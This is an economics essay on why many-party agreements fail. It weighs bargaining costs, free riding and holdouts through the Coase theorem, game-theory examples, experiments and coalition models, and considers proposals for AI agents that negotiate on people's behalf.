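# Free riders and holdouts in many-party agreements when negotiating is cheap

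## Free riders, holdouts and the costs of an agreement

In a many-party agreement, several people, firms or states each accept a duty on the understanding that the others will accept theirs. Examples range from climate treaties and catch limits in shared fisheries to neighbours splitting the bill for a new drain. Many such agreements never form, or later collapse, even though everyone involved would be better off with them. Part of the reason is the effort of negotiating with many parties at once. But some agreements fail even when the parties can easily meet, talk and draft terms, because some parties stay out and enjoy the benefits, some block the deal to get better terms, and some sign and cheat. Economists disagree about which obstacle matters most. The answer affects the choice of remedy, since easier negotiation does little for a deal that people would break anyway.

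### Settling terms, joining and complying

The parties to any agreement first settle its terms, which are who does what, who pays, and how they will check that promises are kept. Each party then decides whether to join, which economists call participation. Finally, each party that has joined decides, often repeatedly, whether to do what it promised, which is called compliance.

Each step depends on the others. A party that expects cheating has little reason to join, and a party that would do well outside the agreement can ask for more while the terms are still being negotiated. Disputes over terms can also block an agreement when the total gain is large. Libecap (2016) points out in *Coasean Bargaining to Address Environmental Externalities* that people who have adapted well to a resource open to everyone may resist rules that would raise the total gain, because the rules could leave them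 worse off.

Within a country, courts handle much of the compliance. If a household signs a contract and does not pay, the others can sue. Suing is one form of enforcement, which means detecting breaches (verification) and penalizing parties that break an agreement or stay out of it. But ordinary contract law binds only those who signed, so nobody can sue a neighbour for declining to join. Sovereign states usually have no court to enforce their agreements, so an agreement among them generally has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it worth joining and keeping even though no outside authority can compel it.

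### Ten households

Suppose ten households live along a river, and a flood wall would cost $90,000 and save each of them $15,000 in damage. If all ten share the cost equally, each pays $9,000 and comes out $6,000 ahead. If one refuses, the other nine can still build the wall for $10,000 each and come out $5,000 ahead, so they may well go on without the tenth. The tenth household then pays nothing, gets the same protection and comes out $15,000 ahead. It is a free rider, a party that benefits from an agreement without joining it or bearing its share of the cost.

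But every household can make the same calculation. If four stay out, the remaining six would have to pay $15,000 each, which is all the wall is worth to each of them, so they would have no reason to build it. Seven payers might all stay in, since each knows that one more departure could stop the wall from being built. Economists call a group a stable coalition if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

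In a different deal, a developer wants the ten plots for a single large building and cannot use only nine. Each plot is worth $300,000 to its owner, and the developer would pay up to $4 million for all ten, so a sale could create $1 million of gains to divide. If nine owners settle for $320,000 each, the developer can pay the tenth up to $1.12 million without losing money. The tenth owner, knowing this, may refuse to sign. That owner is a holdout, meaning a party who withholds consent that the deal needs, either to get better terms or to stop the deal.

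A holdout may be sincere. An owner who grew up in the house may really value it at $2 million, in which case the sale would destroy value and should not happen. The developer cannot tell whether the owner is bluffing. Private information is what a party knows about its own costs, values or abilities that the others cannot observe, and it is a large part of why holdouts are hard to deal with.

The other parties can go ahead without a free rider but not without a holdout. If the engineers find that the flood wall has to cross the tenth household's garden, that household can also hold out, even though its preferences haven't changed.

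*Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use* (Miceli, 2009) presents the two problems in a pair of small models. In the free-rider model, two consumers can each buy one unit of a good that also benefits the other. Suppose a unit costs 10 and is worth 6 to its buyer and another 6 to the other consumer. If both buy, each gains 2. If only one buys, the buyer loses 4 and the other gains 6. Each does better by not buying, whatever the other does, so neither buys.

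In the holdout model, two owners have adjacent plots that are worth more together than apart, and each can sell now or wait. Suppose the plots are worth $300,000 each separately and $800,000 together, and that it costs $50,000 if both owners wait. If both sell now, they get $400,000 each. If one sells and the other waits, the early seller gets $300,000 and the late one $500,000. If both wait, they get $375,000 each. Each owner does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait, and the sale goes through late with $50,000 wasted. Miceli assumes that the owners cannot coordinate. If they could bind themselves to sell together, they would avoid the loss.

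Miceli's remedy for the flood wall is a tax, which amounts to a forced purchase, while the remedy for the land is eminent domain, the power of a government to force a sale at market price. A new highway may call for both, since the state has to assemble the land and then make everybody pay for it. Neither remedy is perfect, because an official cannot observe what a wall or a house is worth to each person. Both also require a government with authority over the parties, which states negotiating a treaty do not have.

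### Negotiation costs and transaction costs

Drawing up either deal takes effort. Dahlman (1979), in *The Problem of Externality*, sorted the costs by the phases of an exchange:

- **Search and information costs** come from finding the other parties and telling them what is on offer. The developer has to learn who owns the ten plots.
- **Bargaining and decision costs** come from haggling and from getting a group to make up its mind, such as evenings in a neighbour's kitchen and lawyers' fees.
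- **Policing and enforcement costs** come from checking that everybody does their part and pursuing those who do not.

Negotiation costs are the costs of finding the other parties, exchanging offers and settling terms, and people who speak of "bargaining costs" often mean only these. Transaction costs also include the costs of monitoring and enforcing the agreement. Dahlman went on to merge search, bargaining and enforcement costs into one kind, losses due to imperfect information, because someone who knew in advance which partners would cheat could refuse to deal with them. This is simpler, but it hides whether a deal failed because the parties couldn't settle its terms or because they wouldn't have kept to them.

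### The Coase theorem

The best-known argument about bargaining and its costs is in the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which considers a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, adding that steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd kept at two, so the cattle-raiser gives up $3 he could have had by keeping a third. He faces the same cost either way and keeps the same number of cattle, so the law affects only which of the two ends up richer.

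The Coase theorem generalises this. If rights are clear, transactions are costless and contracts are enforceable, bargaining reaches an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. An outcome is efficient if no available change would let the winners compensate the losers and still leave a net gain. Coase stressed that somebody has to settle the rights first, because until then the parties have nothing to trade. He also called the assumption of costless transactions very unrealistic, and listed costs ranging from finding a partner to checking that the partner keeps to the contract.

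George Stigler, Coase's colleague at Chicago, named the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook, and economists have disagreed about its content ever since. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, reproduces thirteen published versions with different conditions. Some include conditions on enforcement, and one of these, by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, requires a court system that costs nothing to use. Others require only that there be no transaction costs, so their meaning depends on what counts as a transaction cost. In Medema's own version, the outcome is efficient if the parties are rational and transaction costs are zero. It is also the same whoever starts with the rights if further conditions hold, in particular that getting richer or poorer does not change what people want to buy.

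Medema also points out that whether the theorem is true depends on what counts as a transaction cost. If transaction costs are only the costs of meeting and doing the paperwork, the theorem is false, because strategic behaviour can still prevent a good deal. The ten households can negotiate at no cost and still not get their wall. If transaction costs include everything that might get in the way, including information the parties lack, the theorem is true but close to a tautology. Medema takes the broad definition and replies that every provable theorem is a tautology in this sense. He considers the theorem a useful benchmark because it directs attention to whatever is missing in a real case. That seems right, but a benchmark does not show that real bargaining will succeed.

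The claim that bargaining costs are the main obstacle to agreement also depends on this choice for its meaning. In the broad sense, it is true almost by definition, since the tenth household's refusal to pay counts as a high cost of making it pay. But that is no reason to expect better negotiating tools to get the wall built. In the narrow sense, the claim could be wrong, and researchers can test it by making communication free and watching whether the parties reach a deal and keep it. Recent arguments that AI agents will bring about many more deals, such as *The Coasean Singularity?* and Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, are framed in terms of transaction costs. Krier counts enforcement among these costs but still relies on a state to enforce the contracts.

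The theorem has a further gap at the step where parties decide whether to join an agreement. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, assumed costless enforcement and argued that if agreement is really voluntary, each party first decides alone whether to take part, and only those who take part then bargain. They modeled a public good, which, like the flood wall, benefits payers and non-payers alike. The outcomes in their simple model ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminated the fully efficient outcome.

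### When talk helps

Two small games help show what talk can and cannot do. In both, two players choose at the same time, and each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff first. The payoffs come from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), an article on free, non-binding communication.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Here two partners in a joint enterprise choose how hard to work, and defecting means putting in little effort.

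| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner B: high effort | Partner B: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner A: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Partner A: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If B works hard, A gets 8 by slacking and 7 by working. If B slacks, A gets 6 by slacking and 5 by working. So both slack and get 6, although both could have had 7. A promise by A to work hard changes nothing. A would want B to believe the promise whether or not it was true, and would have no reason to keep it. Even if B believed it, B would do better to slack. Miceli's two consumers are in the same position.

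In a stag hunt, each party wants to cooperate if it is confident that the others will. For example, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch rabbits alone.

| Stag hunt | Hunter B: stag | Hunter B: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter A: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunter A: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If B goes for the stag, A does best to join in, getting 9 instead of 8. If B goes for rabbits, A does best to do the same, getting 7 instead of 0. The danger is that each hunter plays safe because the other might, and talk could help with this. A hunter who says "I will hunt stag", and thinks the other believes it, has every reason to do it. The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that such a promise would help. In this table, a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also gains if the other goes after the stag (8 instead of 7), so the promise is no evidence of what he will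 do. Farrell and Rabin took the objection seriously but suspected that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal.

In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) had students at the University of Pittsburgh play ten rounds of both kinds of game, with a new partner each round. In some sessions, one player in each pair could first send a non-binding message about what he or she would do. In the stag hunt, pairs made the same choice 51% of the time without messages and 84% of the time with them. The payoffs favoured honest messages more than those in the table above, because a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the partner did and so had nothing to gain by lying.

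In the prisoner's dilemma, talk also raised the share of cooperative choices, from 22% to 40%. That is more than the game's logic alone would imply, though most choices were still to defect. Farrell and Rabin suggest a likely reason, which is that people often get some satisfaction from cooperating with a cooperator. This turns a prisoner's dilemma played for moderate stakes into something closer to a stag hunt. In this experiment, a player gained about ten cents by cheating a cooperative partner. It would be rash to expect the same restraint where the prize is a market or a military advantage.

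### Races to the bottom in AI

In a race to the bottom, each party lowers a standard to keep up with the others, and all end up worse off than if they had all maintained the standard. In AI, this would mean that companies or states cut safety work or speed up development because their rivals do.

Two companies might each be deciding whether to spend three more months testing a new model. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would skip the tests even when certain that the other was running them, because a three-month lead is so valuable. In that case, a promise between the two chief executives would achieve little without enforcement. They are in a stag hunt if each would gladly test and would skip only for fear that the other will. Credible reassurance might then be enough. With more companies, the problems of the ten households also appear. One company may stay out of a testing pact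 while the others slow down. If the rest will not sign without a particular company, that company may demand an exemption, and the rest may be unable to tell how much it would really lose under the pact.

There are three main views of why agreements like these fail. On the bargaining-cost view, worthwhile deals fail mainly because finding the parties, exchanging offers and settling terms costs too much, so cheaper negotiation would produce many more of them. On the free-riding view, the parties could easily settle terms, but each does better by leaving the others to contribute, and only changing the incentives to stay out or cheat will alter that. On the holdout view, a deal that needs everyone's consent fails because any party can refuse in the hope of better terms, and the others lack the private information they would need to tell a bluff from a real objection.

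## The view that bargaining costs are the obstacle

The case for this view begins with the part of Coase's 1960 article that gets less attention than its cattle example. By Medema's estimate, about two-thirds of the article concerns the real world, where coordinating people always costs something, whether through markets, firms or governments. There, people trade a right only if the gain from the trade exceeds the cost of making it. Otherwise the holder keeps the right, even if someone else would make better use of it.

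Suppose a factory's dust does $40 of damage to each of 10,000 homes, and no law forbids the dust. A filter would cost $150,000. The owners could pay $15 each for it and come out $25 ahead, a total gain of $250,000. But if it costs $60 a home to find the owner, explain the offer and draw up the papers, the deal costs $600,000 to arrange and nobody attempts it. If the cost of arranging the deal fell to $1 a home, the filter would be well worth buying.

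Coase used the same reasoning to explain why firms exist. Coase (1988) recalled in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* that a firm can organise work internally when that costs less than a separate contract for each task. He also accepted that bargaining among large numbers of people could be too expensive to attempt, which strengthened the case for regulation. This part of the case therefore weakens if bargaining becomes cheap.

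### Krier's proposal

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, argues in an essay written in a personal capacity that AI agents could make bargaining cheap enough to replace much of what governments now do through rules. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he also argues that officials make clumsy rules because they cannot know what each household wants.

Krier's scheme begins with a personal agent, software that acts for one person much as a broker or lawyer would. It learns its owner's preferences in detail, for instance that she tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car if that added less than ten minutes to her commute. It shares these preferences with other people's agents when relevant. People seldom negotiate over such things today because the conversation would take more effort than the deal is worth.

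The agents then turn preferences into prices. In Krier's main example, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma quotes a high price for letting a diesel truck into the street. The delivery company's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a longer route and takes the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the other agents cut the price to zero or below. A ban on diesel would stop both trips. Krier used to live in a part of London that closed its roads to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. Under his scheme, a taxi could pay to cut through.

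Large groups could bargain in the same way. Krier imagines a factory that proposes to raise its emissions, and 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for their consent. To deal with owners who hold out for an absurd sum, he suggests a bargaining club that makes one joint offer. He would settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by giving everyone an equal vote, because what people will pay depends on how rich they are.

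Krier concedes that some of these contracts would cost more to enforce than they are worth. He would handle them with automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part, and with reputation systems, which warn others about cheats. The truck's fee could go into escrow before it enters the street, so nobody would have to sue over a couple of dollars.

This view seems plausible for the truck, but the coalition of residents is a harder case. In Krier's example the residents can sell their consent, but in the dust example the factory is allowed to pollute, so the owners have to raise $150,000 between them, and each can free ride as the ten households could. Krier writes that agents would solve the collective action problem "instantly", and that this works whichever side holds the right at the start. But a faithful agent might well advise an owner to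 let the others pay, since with 10,000 owners her $15 will hardly ever decide whether the factory gets its filter.

### The limits Krier accepts

Krier wants a leaner state but thinks agents would still need one. If the delivery company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay, a role he calls "non-negotiable". Somebody also has to decide whether residents start with a right to quiet or their neighbours with a right to make noise. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He accepts that the choice affects more than who ends up richer, since a poor farmer who needs cash now may sell a right cheaply.

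Bargaining with the state is also difficult. The economist Daron Acemoglu points out that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier hopes that public prices and automated audits would discourage such abuses, though he admits the problem is tricky. A reader commenting on the site of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, also worried about private power, since somebody with a much stronger agent might trick the payment system and bribe the enforcers.

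Krier also excludes catastrophic risks. Someone who means to release a pathogen is not looking for a deal, and no payment could make up for a technology that let one person threaten civilisation. Krier leaves these dangers to the state, which must forbid them outright. Yet he suggests that bargaining between agents, once it has worked for office thermostats and parking disputes, might one day help with disputes between countries. That is a large step, because the courts he relies on for the truck would not be available.

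### What cheap agents might do to markets

Peyman Shahidi of MIT and four co-authors make a related forecast in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people. They observe that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. They expect agents to catch on first where people already pay someone to do this work, as in real estate and recruitment.

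Proponents of this view also expect agents to bargain differently from people, who settle partly because haggling takes up their time. An agent can run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, so it might start bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

Some arrangements among many parties would become practical. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure in which the people on each side of a market, such as job seekers and employers, rank those on the other side. It produces matches in which no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Few markets use the procedure, since hardly anyone wants to rank thousands of jobs. An agent could build the ranking from a paragraph about what its owner likes. This is a good example for the bargaining-cost view, because the main thing missing was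 an easy way to collect people's preferences.

But Shahidi and co-authors predict that cheap agents will also create new frictions. If writing an application takes no effort, each job seeker gains by sending more of them, and employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. Each application also carries less information, because the effort of writing one used to show that the applicant was serious. Platforms might respond by charging for each post, which would bring back some of the friction that agents had removed.

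Sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not. Platforms may also supply agents that steer customers towards whatever benefits the platform. One person could use agents to pose as many people, which would be a serious problem for Krier's coalition because the factory would need to know that the 10,000 agents represented 10,000 real residents.

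The paper leaves open whether people would be better off overall. Most of its examples concern a buyer and a seller, or a worker and an employer, in countries with working courts. The exception is the flood of job applications, where easier communication creates a collective problem that nobody has an individual reason to solve.

### Bargaining experiments

Laboratory experiments offer the cleanest support for the view, because an experimenter can make bargaining almost free and see whether people find the best deal. In the best-known early test, *The Coase Theorem* (1982), Hoffman and Spitzer put subjects in groups of two or three and gave one or two "controllers" in each group the right to choose what everybody would earn. The others could try to change the choice by talking and by offering part of their own earnings.

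For example, suppose the controller's favourite option pays her $11 and the other player $1, while another option pays her $5 and him $9. The second is worth $2 more in total. He can offer her $6.50 to choose it, leaving her with $11.50 and him with $2.50. Both do better than under her favourite, and her right to choose has affected only how they split the money.

*Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) reviews this experiment and its successors. When everyone knew the payoffs and there was a single controller, 89.5% of 114 decisions were efficient. The rate was substantially lower when subjects had limited information or two controllers had to decide jointly. Under this design, a group that only wanted to be fair could appear to be seeking the largest total. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee changed the design in 1985 to separate the two motives,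 and found the efficient outcome in 97% of their experiments.

Bargaining between two or three people is very different from bargaining among 10,000 homeowners, so Hoffman and Spitzer (1986) tested larger groups in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*. In a 2009 survey of this literature, Rachel Croson emphasised that bargaining remained efficient with larger groups, uncertain payoffs and more complicated negotiations. Another review, which pooled results from many experiments, found that transaction costs and time limits made efficient outcomes less likely, while information and face-to-face bargaining made them more likely. These findings match what the bargaining-cost view predicts, and they suggest that people are better at striking deals than a pessimist would expect.

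The experiments provide much less evidence about deals that people might break. In the 1982 experiment, the experimenters enforced every contract. They also assigned subjects to groups, so nobody could stay outside a group and profit from its deal. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, let either of two parties block a trade and have the experimenter take away the good for minimal compensation. This insecurity reduced efficiency only slightly, but the experimenters still enforced any contract the two sides reached.

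### Bargains outside the laboratory

Bargains over pollution and noise are hard to count, partly because no official needs to record them. Deryugina and two colleagues reviewed such bargains, and one of the three had once given the neighbours pears so that they would stop calling the police about a college band. The review also includes larger cases, several of which show that parties can reach a deal when a lot is at stake.

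In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents raised health concerns about ash from its power station. It paid well above market value, and all 221 residents left. Vittel, the French mineral-water company, faced rising nitrate in its spring from nearby farms that were operating legally. It bought some of the farms and signed long-term contracts with 26 farmers, who used less fertiliser in return for an initial payment, an annual fee and other help. Some farmers never signed, but Vittel still protected its water. By 2010 New York City had bought or obtained conservation rights over 100,000 acres around its reservoirs, because this was cheaper than building new treatment plants.

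The prospect of legal action seems to have influenced many of these deals. Nobody sued in Cheshire, but the town's lawyers threatened to. The reviewers conclude that, with one exception, the polluters who paid seem to have done so to avoid a court order. Many other disputes that looked suitable for bargaining went to trial, often because the two sides disagreed about who held the right. Better negotiators might have settled some of these, but an agent cannot trade a right until it is clear who owns it.

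The international cases better separate negotiation from enforcement. In 1972 France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland agreed to compensate a French potash mine for cutting the salt it dumped in the Rhine. The Netherlands, downstream, paid 34% of the cost, and France paid 30%. Negotiations went so badly that the Dutch at one point recalled their ambassador from Paris, yet the four governments kept talking and revised the agreement in 1991. By contrast, Finland, supported by Norway and Sweden, tried for a decade to pay for cleaner smelters in north-western Russia and failed. The reviewers attributed the failure partly to the chaos after the Soviet Union collapsed and partly to the difficulty of writing and enforcing contracts in Russia.

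These cases fit poorly with the idea that bargaining costs are the main obstacle. The parties on the Rhine overcame very high bargaining costs, and in Russia a willing payer was not enough. But these are only two cases, and a chaotic government is also harder to negotiate with.

Evidence on the number of parties is harder to interpret. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins studied American companies drilling into shared oil fields, where each company gains by pumping before the others do. Four or five companies could negotiate an agreement. Ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and larger groups agreed on nothing. Larger groups have more offers to exchange, but they also have more members who might free ride or hold out, so all three views predict this pattern.

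In most of the substantial bargains in the review, a body such as a government or an environmental group acted for a large population. This supports Krier to a point, because an agent could do much of the work of finding people and learning what they want. But some of these bodies also had powers that an agent lacks. In Santa Maria, California, the city council taxed the residents near a foul-smelling cattle feedlot, including any who disliked the deal, and used the money to pay the owner to close it.

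### Enforcement as a transaction cost

Krier, like Coase, defines transaction costs broadly. On that definition, even the failure in Russia would support the bargaining-cost view, because enforcing a contract there cost too much.

The dust example shows how much the difference between negotiating and enforcing can matter. Write G for the total gain from an agreement, N for the negotiation costs, and E for the cost of getting everybody to join and keep to it. The agreement is worth making if

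G > N + E.

In the example, G is $250,000. If agents cut N from $600,000 to $10,000, the filter is worth buying only if E is below $240,000. A lawsuit over an owner's $15 share would cost far more than $15, and no court would hear a claim against an owner who had never signed. The city could solve this with a tax, at little cost per home, but a tax is the sort of compulsory rule that cheap bargaining was supposed to replace.

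Escrow lowers E for some promises. It works for the truck because the company can deposit the whole fee before the truck enters the street. But a promise to refrain from something for years would need a deposit larger than whatever the party could gain by breaking it, and somebody would have to hold the deposit and judge whether a breach had occurred. Agents may be able to help judge breaches, but a party would still have to be willing to put down the money.

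Coase's own remarks support keeping the two kinds of cost separate. He regretted that economists had focused on the case in which bargaining is free, which he had meant as a simple setting to show why transaction costs matter. He joked that people in such a world could experience eternity in a split second, since it would cost nothing to speed up their dealings.

Coase also pointed out that stock and commodity exchanges, which economists often treat as nearly perfect markets, regulate their members' dealings in great detail, settle disputes and punish members who break the rules. They can do this because members fear losing their membership. Shops and wholesalers are too scattered to run such a system, so they rely on the state's courts. The low cost of trading on an exchange therefore depends on enforcement that is already in place.

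Cheaper negotiation should therefore help most where N is large and E is small, as with noise, parking and deliveries in a country with courts. Treaties often look like the reverse, with a small N and a large E. The governments know who the parties are and employ professional negotiators, and the talks usually cost little compared with the sums at stake. But there is no equivalent of a city council that can tax a government to make it pay its share.

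## The view that free riding is the obstacle

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case for this view in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each can enjoy what the others provide without contributing. A small group may succeed, since one member's share of the benefit can be large enough to justify contributing. In a large group, a single contribution makes hardly any difference. Olson expected large groups to fail unless somebody compelled their members to contribute or gave them a separate reward for it, which he used to explain why labour unions so often wanted compulsory membership.

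This argument does not depend on how hard it is to negotiate. An obvious objection is that if the members can negotiate without difficulty and courts enforce contracts, they could sign a contract that makes all of them pay.

### Deciding whether to take part

Dixit and Olson answered that nobody has to come to the meeting. Suppose the ten households can meet for free, and everybody who attends signs a binding contract to share the $90,000 cost of the flood wall equally. They build it only if at least seven come, since a smaller group would gain nothing by building it.

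If exactly seven households come, the outcome is efficient, since all ten houses stay dry. But each of the seven gains only about $2,100, while the three that stay at home gain $15,000 each, so every household would rather be one of the three, and they haven't settled which three it will be. Suppose instead that each household decides independently and comes with the same probability. If that probability is about 29%, coming and staying at home are equally attractive, so no household has a reason to change its behaviour. Seven or more households then come less than 1% of the time.

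Talk might help the households agree beforehand on which seven should pay. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran an experiment in which subjects first decided whether to take part, and the participants then bargained over a public good. The groups fell short of full efficiency, as the theory predicts, but they did better than it implies, particularly when there were more players. People in the laboratory therefore seem to free ride less than the theory assumes. Letting subjects talk before they decided did little to help them reach the efficient outcome.

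Dixit and Olson also outlined a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency, which is close to what Olson had recommended in 1965.

### Ten parties and a binding agreement

The flood wall is all-or-nothing, but when parties agree to cut pollution, each can contribute more or less, and they can set the terms to suit whoever has joined. Harstad (2024) works through a simple model of this kind in *On International Cooperation*.

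Suppose that several countries share an atmosphere, and that each already cuts its emissions as far as suits it alone. Write x for any further cut that a country makes. Its gain compared with having no agreement is

gain = −b·x²/2 + c × (the others' further cuts).

Here c is the value to a country of each unit that another country cuts, and b determines how fast the cost of the country's own cuts rises. That cost is net of the benefit the country gets from them.

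The countries that join form a coalition, and they choose the cuts that give the members the largest combined gain. If the coalition has m members, one more unit from a member costs that member b·x and gives c to each of the other m − 1. The members stop where the two are equal, so each cuts

x = (m − 1)c/b.

Countries outside the coalition make no further cuts. Members spend nothing on negotiating, agree at once on the best plan, and are bound by it. The model leaves out cheating by members, so the only possible problem is that a country stays out.

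With ten countries and b = c = 1, the gains are as follows.

| Members | Each member's cut | Gain of each member | Gain of a member that leaves | Total gain of all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 48 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 90 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 140 |
| 8 | 7 | 24.5 | 42 | 308 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 | 405 |

With all ten in the coalition, each country gains 40.5. A country that leaves avoids the 40.5 cost of its cuts. The other nine respond by cutting 8 units each instead of 9, so the leaver loses only 9 units of their cuts and gains 72. With four members, leaving still pays, since a country gains 6 by leaving and 4.5 by staying. With three, a member gains 2 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. So at most three countries will stay, and the ten together gain 48 out of a possible 405.

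The result holds for any values of b and c. A member gains (m − 1)²/2 × c²/b, and a leaver gains (m − 1)(m − 2) × c²/b. The factor c²/b cancels, so staying is at least as good as leaving when m − 1 ≥ 2(m − 2), which means m ≤ 3. If pollution became twice as harmful, the gain from full cooperation would quadruple, but still no more than three countries would join.

The example is hard to reconcile with the bargaining-cost view, because better negotiating tools could not improve on the free talk and binding terms that the negotiators already have. But the number three depends on assumptions about costs and about how the other members respond when one leaves, and several economists have questioned both.

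### Agreements where the gains are largest

The shortfall grows quickly with the number of countries. In a world of three, a coalition of three achieves everything possible. In a world of five it achieves 18 of a possible 40, and in a world of twenty only 108 of 3,610. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) reached a similar conclusion with two models. One determined the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders together. In the other, countries interacted repeatedly, and a punishment was credible only if they would not later agree to drop it. In both, agreements could improve little on having none when many countries shared the resource.

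The potential gain per country also matters. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, retell an example of Barrett's in which each country can cut one unit of emissions at a fixed cost, and each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. Suppose again that there are ten countries. If a cut costs 8.5, a coalition gains from cutting only if it has at least nine members, so nine countries join and each is indispensable. The ten countries together gain 13.5 out of a possible 15. If a new technology reduces the cost to 1.5, a coalition of two is enough, and the other eight countries free ride. The possible gain rises to 85, but the countries realise only 17.

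This helps explain why an agreement that nearly every country signs can be a poor sign. In 1992 about 150 countries signed each of the UN conventions on climate change and biological diversity. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization asked whether such treaties achieve full cooperation or merely codify what countries would have done without them, which we can't tell from the number of signatures.

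The size of Olson's "small group" depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, used a prisoner's dilemma with many players to prove Olson's conjecture that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation. For some problems three countries were already too many, and for others 200 still counted as small. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the limit is three for a new kind of agreement without looking at its costs and benefits.

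### Two parties and three

Defenders of the Coase theorem can object that a flood wall or a clean atmosphere is an unfair test of it. The theorem assumes clear rights, and nobody can own the protection a flood wall gives and charge the neighbours for it. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, answered this objection with an example in which owners can refuse access.

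Two families have houses on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A cheap one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The good cable would leave them 16 to share, or 8 each, while the cheap one would leave 15. Suppose that family A refuses to discuss the matter until family B has bought a cable, and then bargains for access. If they split the value of A's access equally, B gets 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from buying the cheap cable and 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from buying the good one. B buys the cheap one, and A gets 10, more than the 8 it would have got by cooperating. The example came from the Stockholm archipelago, where one of the two economists had rented a house whose owner did not want to chip in for a cable.

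The loss in this case is only 1, and a small change in the rules removes it. If family A can leave behind a binding promise to add 1.5 towards a good cable, B buys the good one, and both do better. So the result depends on the definition of voluntary bargaining. Ellingsen and Paltseva use a definition from Dixit and Olson, under which a party can refuse to hear offers for as long as it likes but cannot leave an offer of its own while doing so. They regard the right to refuse as uncontroversial but admit that the ban on leaving an offer is debatable.

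They also considered adding rounds of negotiation. If joining is final but a refusal holds for only one round, the parties in their model reach the efficient outcome given enough rounds. That is encouraging for Krier's proposal, since software agents could carry out extra rounds at almost no cost. But Ellingsen and Paltseva reject this version of the game because it forces reluctant parties to keep negotiating. A party that profits from staying out can tell its agent not to answer.

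In a later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen (2016) modelled contract negotiations more generally and found that two parties reach efficient outcomes whether or not they are free to stay away. With three or more parties who are free to stay away, they found situations in which every equilibrium they considered consistent was inefficient, usually because the parties provided too little of a public good. A party that walks away from a two-party contract leaves no agreement to free ride on, but if one of three parties walks away, the other two can still sign and the third enjoys the result. Similarly, in the table above, a member that leaves a pair gets nothing, while a member that leaves a trio still gets 2.

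The bargaining experiments with two or three people are therefore weak evidence about larger agreements that parties can choose not to join. Vittel's contracts with individual farmers are also more like a series of two-party deals than a treaty.

Bloch and Gomes's *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options* (2004) shows more generally that patient parties can reach an efficient agreement if what each gets by leaving does not depend on what the others then do. Otherwise, every equilibrium of the kind they study may be inefficient. A homeowner who rejects the developer's offer still has a house worth $300,000, whatever the neighbours do. A household that refuses to pay for a flood wall gains $15,000 if the others build it and nothing if they don't, so it has to judge whether they will go ahead anyway.

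### Coalitions larger than three

Many real agreements have far more than three members, and economists have tried to explain why. Karp and Simon argued that the pessimistic result depends on cost functions that researchers chose for convenience. They showed that a stable coalition has at most three members if each unit of cuts is worth the same and the cost of the next unit rises at a constant or increasing rate. Harstad's example meets both conditions. But the cost of the next unit often rises in steps, because countries can switch from one technology to another. In that case, a stable coalition can be any size.

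For instance, suppose that each of ten countries can cut one unit for 1.5, and a further ten units for 9.5 each by replacing its power stations. Every unit is again worth 1 to every country. A coalition of all ten makes both cuts, because each unit is worth 10 to its members in total, and each member gains 110 − 96.5 = 13.5. If one country left, each unit would be worth only 9 to the other nine, so they would make only the small cut. The country that left would then gain only 9, so no country leaves, and the ten obtain the full possible gain.

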